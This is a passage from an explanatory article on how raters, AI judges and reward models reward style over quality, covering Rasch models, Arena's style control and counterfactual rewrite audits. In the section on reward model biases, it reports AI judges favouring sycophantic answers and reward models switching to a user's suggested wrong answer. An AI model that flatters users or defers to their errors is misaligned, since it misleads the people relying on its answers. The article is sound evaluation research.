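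The ceiling also depends on what counts as a system. When Anand treated each model as one system, instead of counting its three prompt configurations separately, the MT-Bench ceiling fell from 0.60 to 0.40. The answers and scores were the same, but much of the variation had come from the prompts rather than the models. Some of the difference between configurations may be stylistic, since a system prompt can change a model's style considerably.

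Taking the system as the object of measurement also makes shared taste harder to average out. If the judges like bold type, a model that uses it in every answer benefits on every question, however many there are. Anand found that length explained 13% to 17% of the variance between systems on the public benchmarks. Any part of this that came from a taste for length counted towards σ²(system), as if it were quality. On a set of questions that specified format and length, length and score were almost uncorrelated.

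Anand also checked reliability against expert opinion, using a benchmark of summaries that three experts had rated. Going from one judge and 10 texts to nine judges and 50 texts raised the coefficient from 0.71 to 0.96. The rank correlation with the experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71, and it stopped rising well before the largest design. The invented example has the same pattern, although in Anand's study nobody knows whether the judges and experts differed because of style.

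Judges agreed much more when Anand asked them to pick the better of two answers instead of giving a score. The single-judge ceiling rose to 0.986, so by this measure one judge is enough. But some of this agreement could come from a shared preference for certain formatting.

### The missing facet

None of these studies varied style while holding content constant. Sunkavalli varied judges, versions and repetitions, Song and colleagues varied raters and topics, and Anand varied systems, questions and judges. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) varies the components of an automated essay scorer, but not style. It crosses 300 writers and two tasks with six encoders, which turn text into numbers, and four scoring heads, which turn those numbers into a score. Developers could cross the parts of a reward model in the same way, but to measure an effect of style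 they would still need several versions of each text, with the same content in different styles.

RM-Bench comes closest to providing the necessary data, because each prompt has a better and a worse answer, both written in the same three styles. If several reward models scored all six versions for each of the roughly 1,330 prompts (*AdaJudge*, 2026), an analyst could separate the effects of quality, style and reward model. However, the short versions lose some content, and three styles are too few for conclusions about style in general. If style effects follow a normal distribution, a variance of 0.10 estimated from four styles is compatible with a true value from about 0.03 to 1.4, even when other errors are negligible. With 20 styles, the range narrows to about 0.06 to 0.21.

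Human raters are difficult to use in a fully crossed design, because someone who reads the same content in 20 styles will soon notice and may start comparing the versions. Developers can show each person only one version of each piece of content and fill the gaps with a statistical model, but this requires further assumptions. AI judges can score each version in a separate call, with no memory of the others. Sunkavalli's 110,571 calls cost about $460. At that price, five judges could score 100 pieces of content in 20 styles for about $42, so the main expense would be writing 2,000 versions in which only the style changes.

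## How does a many-facet Rasch model separate a rater's taste from quality?

When each rater sees only one version of each piece of content, the raters' average scores are hard to compare, because a low average may come from a harsh rater or from weak answers. A many-facet Rasch model estimates the raters' harshness and the answers' quality together. John Linacre published it in 1989, building on Georg Rasch's model of test results. Language examiners use it to correct for harsh and lenient markers, and Sunkavalli used it to look for halo effects in AI judges. With two extra terms, it can also estimate how much taste in style affects scores.

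### The basic model

The model describes how a rater chooses between neighbouring marks on a scale:

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = quality − criterion difficulty − rater severity − threshold k

Here P(k) is the probability that the rater gives mark k. A criterion is more difficult when answers of a given quality get high marks on it less often. Threshold k is the extra difficulty of getting mark k instead of the mark below it. All the terms are in logits, the unit for the logarithm of odds. One more logit of quality multiplies the odds of the higher mark by about 2.7, and one more logit of severity divides them by the same factor.

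Suppose raters mark an answer of quality 1 on a three-point scale with thresholds of −1 and 1, using a criterion of difficulty 0. For a rater with a severity of 0.5, the log-odds of giving a 2 rather than a 1 are 1.5, and the log-odds of giving a 3 rather than a 2 are −0.5. The probabilities of a 1, 2 and 3 are 12%, 55% and 33%, so the average mark is 2.21. A rater with a severity of −0.5 would give the same answer an average mark of 2.57. Fitting the model estimates the qualities, severities and thresholds that best explain the observed marks.

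The model's results can differ greatly from raw averages. In the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), Thomas Eckes analyses essays from a test of German as a foreign language, which 18 raters marked from 2 to 5 on three criteria. Raters 10 and 14 gave almost the same average mark, 3.48 and 3.45, but rater 14 had better essays. For an essay of average quality, the model predicts 3.94 from rater 10 and 3.15 from rater 14. The most severe and most lenient raters were 4.64 logits apart, or 1.23 marks on an average essay, even though all the raters had extensive training.

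### Why raters have to overlap

This adjustment works only if the raters mark some of the same answers. If one rater marks answers 1 to 50 and another marks answers 51 to 100, low marks from the second rater could mean that the rater is severe or that the answers are worse. Adding one logit to both that rater's severity and the quality of answers 51 to 100 leaves every prediction unchanged, so both explanations fit the marks equally well.

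The overlap between raters can be small. One design in the Council of Europe chapter has ten candidates and four raters. The first nine candidates each have one rater, and the tenth has all four. This takes 13 ratings per task, compared with 40 if every rater marked every candidate. But the comparison between raters then depends on one candidate, so the severity estimates will be imprecise.

Styles need a similar link. As in generalizability theory, some content has to appear in both ornate and plain versions, unless the analyst has independent information about quality. If no ornate answer has a plain version, the analyst can add one logit to the raters' liking for ornament, subtract one from the quality of every ornate answer, and get the same predictions.

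### Checking a rater against the model

The fitted model predicts an average mark for each rating, and a variance around it. The standardised residual measures how far the actual mark was from the prediction:

z = (actual mark − predicted mark) / √(predicted variance)

A rater's outfit statistic is the average of z² over their marks. Infit is the same average weighted by the predicted variance, which makes it less sensitive to a few very unexpected marks. Both should be close to 1. Linacre suggests accepting values from 0.5 to 1.5, and other researchers prefer about 0.7 to 1.3. A high value means the rater's marks vary more erratically than the model predicts, and a low value means they vary too little, perhaps because of halo or because two raters consulted each other.

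An unusual taste in style raises a rater's infit only slightly. Suppose half the answers are ornate and one rater likes ornament 0.6 logits more than the others. The severity estimate absorbs the average effect, which leaves the rater 0.3 logits too generous to ornate answers and 0.3 too harsh on plain ones. If the predicted variance is 1, infit rises from 1 to about 1.09. The rater would pass the usual check, though this taste is three times as strong as the 0.2 preference that training could turn into a habit in the earlier example.

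Raters also differ in how much of the scale they use. Jin and Eckes (2022) describe centrality as a tendency to give marks that cluster around the middle of the scale more than the answers justify. Analysts can detect it by estimating separate thresholds for each rater, because widely spread thresholds are a sign of it. For example, an answer whose quality is one logit above the rater's severity gets the middle mark 47% of the time if the thresholds are −1 and 1, and 87% of the time if they are −3 and 3. If developers turn the marks of a rater with high centrality into preference pairs, many of the pairs will be ties.

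### Adding style to the model

To estimate taste, the analyst records the style of each answer and adds two terms:

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = quality + shared taste + own taste − criterion difficulty − rater severity − threshold k

Shared taste is the effect of an answer's style on raters as a group. Own taste is the extra effect of that style on one rater, and by convention it averages to zero across raters. When either differs between styles, the same rater can give different marks to two answers of equal quality. Psychometricians call this differential functioning, and usually test for it across groups of people rather than writing styles.

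Eckes, for example, checked whether the German test's raters treated women and men equally. Each essay had a label with the candidate's full name, so bias was possible. Women's essays came out 0.66 logits higher than men's. The ratings alone could not show whether the women had written better or the raters had favoured them. Eckes relied on earlier research, which had found a slight female advantage in verbal tasks, to conclude that the women had written better.

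Individual raters were easier to check because the analysis only had to compare them with one another. Eckes first estimated everything except the rater-by-gender effects, then held those estimates fixed while calculating each rater's effect and its standard error. None of the 18 raters had a significant effect. In a similar search across raters and criteria, 18.5% of the 54 combinations had an effect at least twice its standard error, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Many raters were relatively harsh on one criterion and lenient on another.

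Style presents the same difficulty as gender. Comparing raters with one another reveals their own tastes, but not a shared one.

### What cancels when raters compare two answers

Preference data contains choices instead of marks. To see what changes, suppose first that a rater accepts or rejects each answer separately. Let an answer's value be its quality plus any effect of taste. The odds that the rater accepts an answer are then exp(value − severity), if difficulty and threshold are zero. If the rater accepts exactly one of answers a and b, the odds that it is a are

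exp(value of a − severity) / exp(value of b − severity) = exp(value of a − value of b)

Severity cancels, and what remains is the Bradley-Terry model. *Comparative judgement in undergraduate mathematics* notes that education researchers interpret Bradley-Terry in this way, as a conditional Rasch model. A harsh rater and a lenient one can therefore give equally useful comparisons. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement*, add the condition that judges must share criteria. Taste can break that condition, because its effect depends on the answer and so doesn't cancel:

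P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(difference in quality + difference in shared taste + difference in own taste)

Suppose a plain answer has a quality of 1.0 and an ornate one has a quality of 0.6. Raters share a liking for ornament worth 0.5, and some have an extra liking or dislike worth 0.6:

| Taste for ornament | Plain answer's lead | Plain answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 60% |
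| Shared liking only | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 47.5% |
| Shared liking and extra liking | −0.1 − 0.6 = −0.7 | 33% |
| Shared liking and opposing dislike | −0.1 + 0.6 = 0.5 | 62% |

If half the raters have the extra liking and the other half have the opposing dislike, the plain answer wins 47.7% of their comparisons, almost the same as with the shared liking alone. The shared liking remains, so a reward model trained on these labels would learn to score the worse answer slightly higher.

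Estimating one person's taste takes many comparisons. Even an analyst who already knew the quality difference and the shared taste would need about 90 plain-against-ornate pairs from one rater to have an 80% chance of detecting an extra liking of 0.6. Juzek and Ward's participants judged at most 20 pairs each. With so few pairs per person, an analyst can estimate how much tastes vary across the group more reliably than what any one person likes.

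### Style control on a chatbot leaderboard

The best-known use of a shared style term is on Arena, the chatbot leaderboard formerly called LMArena. LMSYS (2024), the organisation behind the site at the time, introduced "style control" in August 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe it as a Bradley-Terry regression with extra variables:

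P(answer A wins) = sigmoid(strength of A's model − strength of B's model + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + c₃z₃ + c₄z₄)

The four z variables measure differences in length, headings, bold type and lists, and the regression estimates their coefficients c together with the models' strengths. The length variable is the difference in tokens divided by the total for both answers. A 20-token difference therefore gives a value of 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

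Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose considerably. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to tie for first place.

The regression can separate style from strength because it gives each model a single strength for all its answers. A model writes longer answers to some prompts than to others, so the regression can compare its results when its answers are long and when they are short. If each model used about the same amount of bold type in all its answers, the difference in bold type would depend almost entirely on which two models were competing, and the regression could hardly separate the effect of bold type from the models' strengths.

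But because the regression gives each model a single strength, it also ignores changes in quality from one answer to the next. A model may write more when it explains its reasoning, and voters may like the explanation itself. Suppose the extra length is worth 0.2 to voters as a matter of taste, and the explanation is worth 0.3. The regression gives length a coefficient of 0.5, so the adjustment removes the value of the explanation along with the taste for length. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem, using reasoning as their example, and say they hope to run randomised trials.

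Arena has since changed the regression. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons between two models in March 2026. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. In May, Arena added a variable for each bias. It had also found in August 2025 that style affects votes differently when chatbots search the web, and returned its search leaderboard to ordinary Bradley-Terry while it studied the difference. A style coefficient from one kind of request may therefore be wrong for another.

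Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that controls for loading time as well as length and formatting. Controlling for loading time addresses the concern in *compar:IA* that people may prefer whichever answer arrives sooner. Regressions like these estimate voters' average taste but have no term for an individual voter's taste, which analysts could add only if they knew who cast each vote.

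### Adjusting the ratings of OpenAI's summaries

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2025) applies the many-facet model to ratings from one of OpenAI's early RLHF projects. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources ("policies" in the paper). Most were language models, but one was a set of human-written summaries and another used the first three sentences of each article.

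Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish measured agreement on the 371 summaries that at least two people had rated. They used weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Kappa ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. These values were low partly because raters gave a 7 to a large share of the summaries, which makes a high kappa hard to reach. On accuracy, two raters gave the same mark 68.5% of the time. Still, kappa was lowest for coherence, which was the criterion closest to style because it covered readability and correct English.

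Most raters had severities near zero, but three were consistently lenient and three mostly severe. One of the severe raters, rater 10, also kept to the middle of the scale. Adjusting for severity and centrality changed the ranking:

| Ranking method | Order of the leading models |
|---|---|
| Average marks | T5, then a model trained on human-written news summaries, then an RLHF model |
| Rasch-type model without rater terms | T5, then the RLHF model, then the model trained on news summaries |
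| Many-facet model | Two RLHF models, then T5 and the model trained on news summaries |

With the many-facet model, the two RLHF models also moved above the human-written summaries in the ranking. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw averages had misrepresented the models, and that harsh marks from raters such as rater 10 had lowered one RLHF model's score.

There are reasons to be cautious about the new ranking. Most raters who scored an article scored all 19 summaries of it, so a rater who was equally harsh on everything would have lowered every source's average by a similar amount. A large change in the ranking suggests that raters were harsher on some sources than on others, and the severity estimates did vary by source. Some of that variation may be noise from small samples, but some could be taste. A rater who dislikes how one model writes will look severe when rating that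 model. Without a style term, the adjustment would remove this dislike as severity, whether or not the summaries deserved the lower marks.

The study also fitted the model separately for each source, because a version with all the sources could not be estimated. Each fit has its own zero point, so comparisons between sources are valid only if the fits are placed on a common scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe the work as a proof of concept. It shows that a ranking can depend heavily on how analysts handle raters, but it is weaker evidence that the RLHF models wrote the best summaries.

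### Placing AI judges on a human scale

If an analyst has an independent estimate of quality, the model can measure each judge's bias against it. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) uses an estimate from human ratings. More than 11,000 people had rated 50,070 social media comments on ten questions about hatefulness, ranging from disrespect to calls for genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine AI models answer the same questions. They fixed each comment's hatefulness and each question's difficulty at the values that fitted the human ratings, then estimated the AI judges' severities.

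In this study, a severe judge needs stronger evidence before calling a comment hateful. All nine AI judges were less severe than the median person, so they found signs of hatefulness more readily. In a wider set of 33 models, more capable models tended to be more severe, with a correlation of 0.52.

The group a comment targeted is analogous to style in a reward model audit. The study estimated a separate effect for each pairing of the nine judges with the 14 target groups, and 82 of these 126 effects were significant. All nine judges were more likely to rate comments about Muslims as hateful than their overall severity predicted, and most were less likely to do so for comments about gay people. Because the human ratings define the scale, these effects measure only how the AI judges differ from people and can't establish which side was biased.

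Sachdeva and Boudol also reversed the order of the questions. Most judges became more severe, but the change was significant only for the four least capable models. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring responses fell by almost half.

Judges can agree on which response to choose even when the responses don't form a working scale. On a working scale, thresholds should rise from one response to the next, since "strongly agree" should take more hatefulness than "agree". For the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the AI judges' thresholds were in no consistent order. Yet the judges agreed well on the violence question, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement. A developer who uses a five-point rubric for "engaging" should check the thresholds before treating a 5 as more engaging than a 4.

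### What remains after the adjustment

Without a style term, a rater's own taste ends up in the residuals, along with everything else that the model leaves out. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, compared the residuals of people and AI judges. They used 1,600 summaries that eight people had rated on four criteria, and had 17 small open models rate the same summaries. They fitted the many-facet model to each group separately, then calculated for each summary and criterion

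residual hardness = average size of (actual mark − predicted mark)

A high value means the marks were far from what the summary's quality, the raters' severities and the criterion's difficulty would predict. People and AI judges agreed moderately about quality (correlation 0.37) but much less about which cases were hard (0.145).

The difference between AI judges and people depended on the criterion. Cong and colleagues called a case hard for a group of judges if its value was above that group's median. For consistency (whether the source article supports the summary's claims), 75% of cases were hard for the AI judges and 51% for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%, respectively. The consistency result makes sense because checking claims against a source is demanding for small models.

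The low figure for coherence has at least two explanations. The AI judges may have applied the criterion more steadily than people did, or they may have shared a taste in how a summary should read. A shared taste leaves small residuals because the model counts it as part of quality. The study did not vary style, so it can't distinguish between them.

The weak correlation in hardness may also be partly noise. Each human value is an average over few ratings, and random error in either set of values lowers the correlation. But the correlation stayed low, at 0.09, when Cong and colleagues compared the three human experts with the seven largest AI judges, whose quality estimates correlated at 0.69. They caution that residual hardness can reflect disagreement, a badly fitting model or anything else the model omits. An auditor can therefore use it to find cases worth reading, but not to identify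 a taste.

### Shared taste and the zero point

The most serious objection to using this model to find hidden preferences is that its scale is relative. Analysts usually set the raters' average severity to zero, so a rater is severe only in comparison with the others. *Detecting Rater Effects with a Multi-Faceted Rating Scale Model* (1997) calls the approach a "normative framework". If all the raters become one logit harsher, every answer's estimated quality falls by one logit and every rater's estimated severity stays the same. Likewise, if each answer appears in only one style, the model adds a shared liking for ornament to the estimated quality of the ornate answers. In the earlier example, the ornate answer would have an estimated quality of 1.1 instead of 0.6, and every rater could fit the model perfectly.

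Fixing the quality estimates in advance, as Sachdeva and Boudol did, avoids this, but the estimates can then reflect the tastes of whoever supplied them. Expert ratings can reveal a taste that ordinary raters share only if the experts don't share it.

### Should the data fit the model?

Researchers in the Rasch tradition expect data to fit the model rather than adjusting the model to suit the data. If a rater or criterion fits badly, they investigate it and may revise the rubric or retrain the rater. They accept this restriction because, when the data fits, comparisons between answers don't depend on which raters marked them.

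Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, object that two of the model's assumptions may be unrealistic. It treats all raters as equally consistent, and all criteria as equally good at separating strong answers from weak ones. Generalised models drop these assumptions by multiplying the log-odds by a slope that is larger for more consistent raters and more informative criteria. In a comparison, this gives

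P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(rater's consistency × (value of a − value of b))

Severity still cancels in the generalised model, but a rater's consistency affects the taste inferred from their choices. Suppose two raters each choose the ornate version of the same content 62% of the time. The ordinary model estimates a taste of 0.5 for both. If the second rater is half as consistent as the first, the generalised model estimates that rater's taste at 1.0. The second rater would give up twice as much quality for ornament, but chooses less consistently, so the stronger taste produces the same 62%.

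Mignemi and colleagues extend the model further by letting a rater's judgement of an answer depend on the quality of the previous one, and by letting the rater's consistency change over a session as they learn or get tired. They also allow each rater a separate bias towards each answer. These biases could improve the fit without revealing anything about style, because a rater's liking for ornament would be spread across hundreds of them. An auditor would still have to label the ornate answers and check whether the biases towards them were higher.

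Neither version of the model deals well with AI judges that resemble one another. The Winsteps software manual's *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* states that the model treats each rater as "an independent expert", not as a scoring machine. Ten calls to one AI judge don't meet this assumption, so if an analyst enters them as ten raters, the standard errors will be too small and the judge's taste will look like a consensus. Entering them as repeated ratings by one rater solves this for a single judge. The problem is harder to solve for different judges trained on similar data, because their tastes may overlap to an unknown extent.

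## How is a suspected stylistic preference tested in a reward model?

A trained reward model can score the same content in many styles with very little compute, which people can't easily do. A developer who suspects a stylistic preference can therefore run an experiment that varies the style and compares the scores, although many audits start by looking for a correlation between style and score because this needs no new text.

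### Correlation in existing answers

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, used the 160,800 pairs of answers in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. GPT-4 Turbo labelled every answer for 19 features. Two of them, helpfulness and harmlessness, were qualities that the training was meant to reward. The others, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were not. The researchers then fitted a regression:

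reward = baseline for the prompt + b₁ × feature 1 + … + b₁₉ × feature 19 + error

Each b estimates how much the reward differs between answers with and without a feature when the other labelled features are the same. The researchers dropped any feature that the others could predict with an R² above 0.8, because a regression can hardly separate the effects of features that nearly always occur together.

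In a comparison of two open reward models, one trained without HH-RLHF and one trained with it, the coefficient for harmlessness was −0.85 without the data and 2.09 with it. The coefficient for eloquence was 1.40 without the data and 0.81 with it. Training on HH-RLHF seems to have weakened a preference for eloquence without removing it.

But 0.81 measures a preference for eloquence only if eloquent answers don't also differ from the others in some way that the labels miss. Suppose a reward model gives accurate answers one point more than inaccurate ones and ignores layout. If 80% of answers with lists are accurate, but only 50% of answers without them, lists will appear to be worth 0.3 points. Including accuracy in the regression removes this apparent effect only if the accuracy labels are correct. If they are correct 80% of the time, and half the answers have lists, the regression still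 gives lists a coefficient of about 0.2. Revel and colleagues found that some of their labels changed when a different language model assigned them.

Pooling answers to different prompts can also mislead, because some prompts tend to get both long answers and high rewards. *One Bias After Another* measured this effect with 64 answers to each of several hundred prompts. Across five reward models, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.32 in absolute value when all the answers were pooled, but only 0.10 among answers to the same prompt. The smaller figure is the relevant one for best-of-n sampling, which compares only answers to the same prompt. SEAL's regression handles this problem by using a separate baseline for each prompt, but that doesn't correct the missing or mistaken labels.

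### Changing one attribute

Another way to test a suspected stylistic preference is to construct counterfactual pairs, in which the two responses differ in only one attribute, and average the difference in reward across pairs to measure the strength of the bias.

Finding a slight preference for a rare word in human preference data could take hundreds of thousands of comparisons, because most pairs don't contain the word. With a reward model, a developer can put the word into every pair, so a rare attribute is as easy to test as a common one. The model also returns a score instead of just a vote. If the differences in score have a standard deviation of 1, about 200 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a bias strength of 0.2.

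The result can depend on which answers the developer starts from. Writers tend to use lists where lists suit the content, so removing them from those answers may lower the reward more than adding them elsewhere would raise it. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) define separate average effects for the two cases and report that they can differ substantially. The effect of adding an attribute to answers that lack it is probably more useful for predicting whether the attribute will spread.

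### When a rewrite changes too much

Developers usually have a language model do the rewriting, and it tends to change more than they asked for. Reber and colleagues showed this with an attribute that should not affect the reward, namely whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only the opening, but it also corrected the typos.

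The reward model FsfairX scored one of these reviews −7.6 in its original form, which started with a vowel, and −5.6 after GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant. The 2-point difference came from typos that GPT-4o had removed, but comparing these two versions would attribute it to the opening letter. To correct for this, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to start with a vowel again. This second rewrite also scored −5.6. Because neither rewrite had typos, the comparison between them correctly showed that the opening letter had no effect.

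In general, double rewriting estimates

bias strength = average of [r(rewritten version with A) − r(rewritten version without A)]

If an answer lacks attribute A, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it. If the answer has A, the order is reversed. The test compares the scores of the two rewrites and leaves out the original. As the researchers put typos in more of the words, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

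The method assumes that the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions, and that their effect on the reward doesn't depend on whether the answer has the attribute. Changing the length of an answer can easily violate the first assumption, because a language model may add facts when it lengthens an answer and cut them when it shortens one. The two versions then differ in content as well as length, however many times the model rewrites them.

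When Reber and colleagues tested several of the best open reward models of the time, simple averages gave much larger effects for length and complexity than double rewriting did. They suggest that much of the reported length bias may come from how researchers measured it. One of the models was meant to correct FsfairX's biases, including length, and they estimate that it improved on FsfairX less than simple averages implied.

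Some attributes can be changed without a rewriter. A short program can delete the symbols that produce bold type and leave every word in place. For other attributes, developers can ask a rewriter for the smallest possible edit and check the result. *RewardExplainer* (2026), for instance, has GPT-4o add one attribute to an answer while preserving its meaning and quality. Developers can also repeat the test with rewriters from different companies. If the estimates disagree, at least one probably reflects a rewriter's habits. Agreement is weaker evidence that the estimates are free of such effects, because rewriters may share a habit such as tidying up.

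To follow up their regression, Revel and colleagues had a small model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone. They measured how similar the meaning remained and kept only pairs whose labels for helpfulness and harmlessness had not changed. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. Changes in sentiment contributed significantly to the drop, but changes in eloquence did not, even though eloquence had a coefficient of 0.81 in the regression. The follow-up was small and counted only pairs where the reward model's preference reversed, so it could have missed a modest effect.

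### Five attributes and a human baseline

Once an edit is clean enough, the next question is whether people like the result too. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. They used double rewriting to make the pairs, then compared the preferences of four reward models and three AI judges with those of people. Their two measures were

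skew = share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with more of the attribute

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the model's preference differs from that of most human raters

Three people judged each pair. The averages for the four reward models were as follows:

| Attribute | Skew of reward models | Skew of people |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | 89.5% | About the same |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower |
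| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Sycophancy | Lower than people's | About 50% |

Comparison with human preferences shows that a reward model's strong preference is not necessarily a mistaken one. The strongest preference, for lists, was also the one that people shared. Miscalibration was only about 13% for lists, compared with 41% for sycophancy and more than 50% for jargon and vagueness. An earlier study, *From Lists to Emojis* (2025), had already found that preferences for lists, emoji and other formatting are widespread in such models and that training easily amplifies them.

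The reward models appeared nearly neutral about jargon, choosing it in slightly under half of the pairs, but people chose it in only a fifth. If the two sets of choices were unrelated, they would differ on about 49% of pairs. They actually differed on more than 50%, so the reward models were no better than chance at predicting when people would accept jargon.

The AI judges chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, far more often than people or the reward models did.

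The human baseline also has weaknesses. The published agreement rates imply that all three raters made the same choice in only about 16% of the length pairs. Choosing at random between the two responses would produce 25%, although allowing tie votes lowers the figure. The majority verdict on any one pair is therefore weak evidence of what people want, and the overall rate of 33.7% is more reliable than the pair-by-pair miscalibration. With 100 questions, a skew of 60% also has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

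The preference for vagueness is the least certain of the five. The questions were about research on language processing, and the researchers judged the pairs themselves because the topic required expertise. In the published example, the vague version is also a series of labelled topics, while the specific version is ordinary prose. Since the same reward models strongly favoured structured answers, some of their apparent preference for vagueness may be due to layout.

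Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from the data used to train all four reward models. When only one answer in a pair had a list, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these rates correspond to reward gaps of 0.64 and 0.18.

The jargon figure is far above the 20.9% from the controlled pairs. In ordinary data, technical terms often come with expert content, and a reward model can learn to reward the terms themselves. The researchers suggest another explanation, that people notice an attribute more when it is the only thing that changes. On the controlled pairs, the attributes had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. This is consistent with reward models exaggerating imbalances in their training data. But all four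 models learned from the same collection, so the comparison can't show what they would have preferred without the imbalance.

### Correct answers in five reward models

*One Bias After Another* uses a different standard, which is whether a change of style makes a reward model prefer a wrong answer. It tests an older reward model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, and four newer ones. For the length test, the researchers took school mathematics problems and paired a wrong answer with a correct one of similar length, about 170 to 180 words. They then had a language model pad the correct answer to an average of 477 words. The table gives the share of pairs in which each reward model chose the correct answer:

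| Reward model | Normal length | Padded |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct from incorrect answers of equal length, and when lengths differed it favoured the longer answer. The newer models favoured shorter answers. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length and seem to have overcorrected.

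A correlation would have hidden this, because longer answers received higher rewards from all five models on the varied prompts of RewardBench 2, with rank correlations from 0.27 to 0.61. Whether length raises or lowers the reward may also depend on the type of request, since the older Skywork models in the previous study gave higher rewards to longer answers on everyday questions. The padding test has a flaw too, because the language model rewrote only the correct answers, so some of the drop may come from errors or other marks it introduced.

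One test of hedging adds the fixed phrase "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of an answer and leaves the rest almost unchanged. When the correct answer was hedged this way and the wrong one was not, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On mathematics questions, the Llama-based Skywork model chose the hedged correct answer over the confident wrong one only 26.5% of the time. A developer might reasonably want confidence to raise the score of a correct answer, but all five models generally preferred it in wrong answers too.

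For sycophancy, the researchers kept only questions that a reward model answered correctly on its own, then added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. The models switched to the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The newest models were not uniformly better, with rates of 24% for the larger Qwen-based model and 58% for the Allen Institute's, close to DeBERTa's 63%.

The order of the options in a question also affected accuracy. When the question listed the possible answers in a sentence, the Llama-based Skywork model's accuracy on mathematics differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the correct option came first or last. On a general knowledge test, the gap was under 2 points. DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the newer models tended to favour the first.

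The study's evidence linking reward to the styles of particular language models is correlational. The correlation was weak on average, at about 0.1, but all five reward models gave higher rewards to text in the style of Qwen2.5-7B, one of the ten language models, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37.

This does not look like a simple preference for models related to the reward model, because the two Qwen-based reward models had correlations of only 0.06 and −0.05 with the language models they were built from. Qwen2.5-7B may write better answers than most of the others, or its style may resemble the answers preferred in the training data. Telling these explanations apart would require rewriting the same content in the styles of different models.

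### A beauty standard in image reward models

Reward models that score generated images can also have a preferred look. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, tested for one by editing 100 photographs of celebrities. An editing model changed one of 40 attributes at a time, such as age, hair colour or attractiveness, at four randomly chosen strengths. This produced 16,000 images, which they scored with five reward models trained on human preferences and, as a control, two other scorers.

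Attractiveness had the strongest correlation with reward in four of the five reward models, with values from 0.49 to 0.68. In the fifth, ImageReward, it ranked fourth, at 0.30. ImageReward's raters had instructions that emphasised fidelity and matching the prompt over personal taste. Attractiveness was not among the top five attributes for either control.

Editing a face to make it more attractive can also change other attributes. The editing model learned attractiveness from labels on celebrity photographs, so a more attractive face may also be younger or thinner. The model may also produce cleaner images when it edits in one direction than in the other. To rule out editing flaws, Mannering and colleagues scored real photographs with HPSv3, the only one of the five reward models trained on real images. Its scores had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness in each of two collections. But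 unedited photographs have the original problem with correlations, since attractive people may also appear in better photographs.

Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, shows that testing with edited images can be badly misleading. Xu lightened and darkened the skin in images of faces, changing nothing else, and scored the results with LAION-Aesthetics, which developers use to select training images. The scorer strongly favoured darker skin on 54 computer-generated faces. On 210 real photographs, the preference reversed and was less than a sixth as large. The main effect on these photographs was that both edits lowered the score.

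Xu therefore added a placebo that changed the brightness of everything except the skin by the same amount, and it lowered the score about as much as darkening the skin did. LAION-Aesthetics was mostly penalising the alteration itself, so an audit that had only darkened the skin could have reported a preference for light skin. A similar check for text would be a rewrite that leaves the suspected attribute unchanged. Changing body shape caused worse problems because stretching an image distorts it. The scores varied with the amount of distortion and had almost no correlation with the body's width. Xu concludes that this kind of edit can't measure a preference about body shape.

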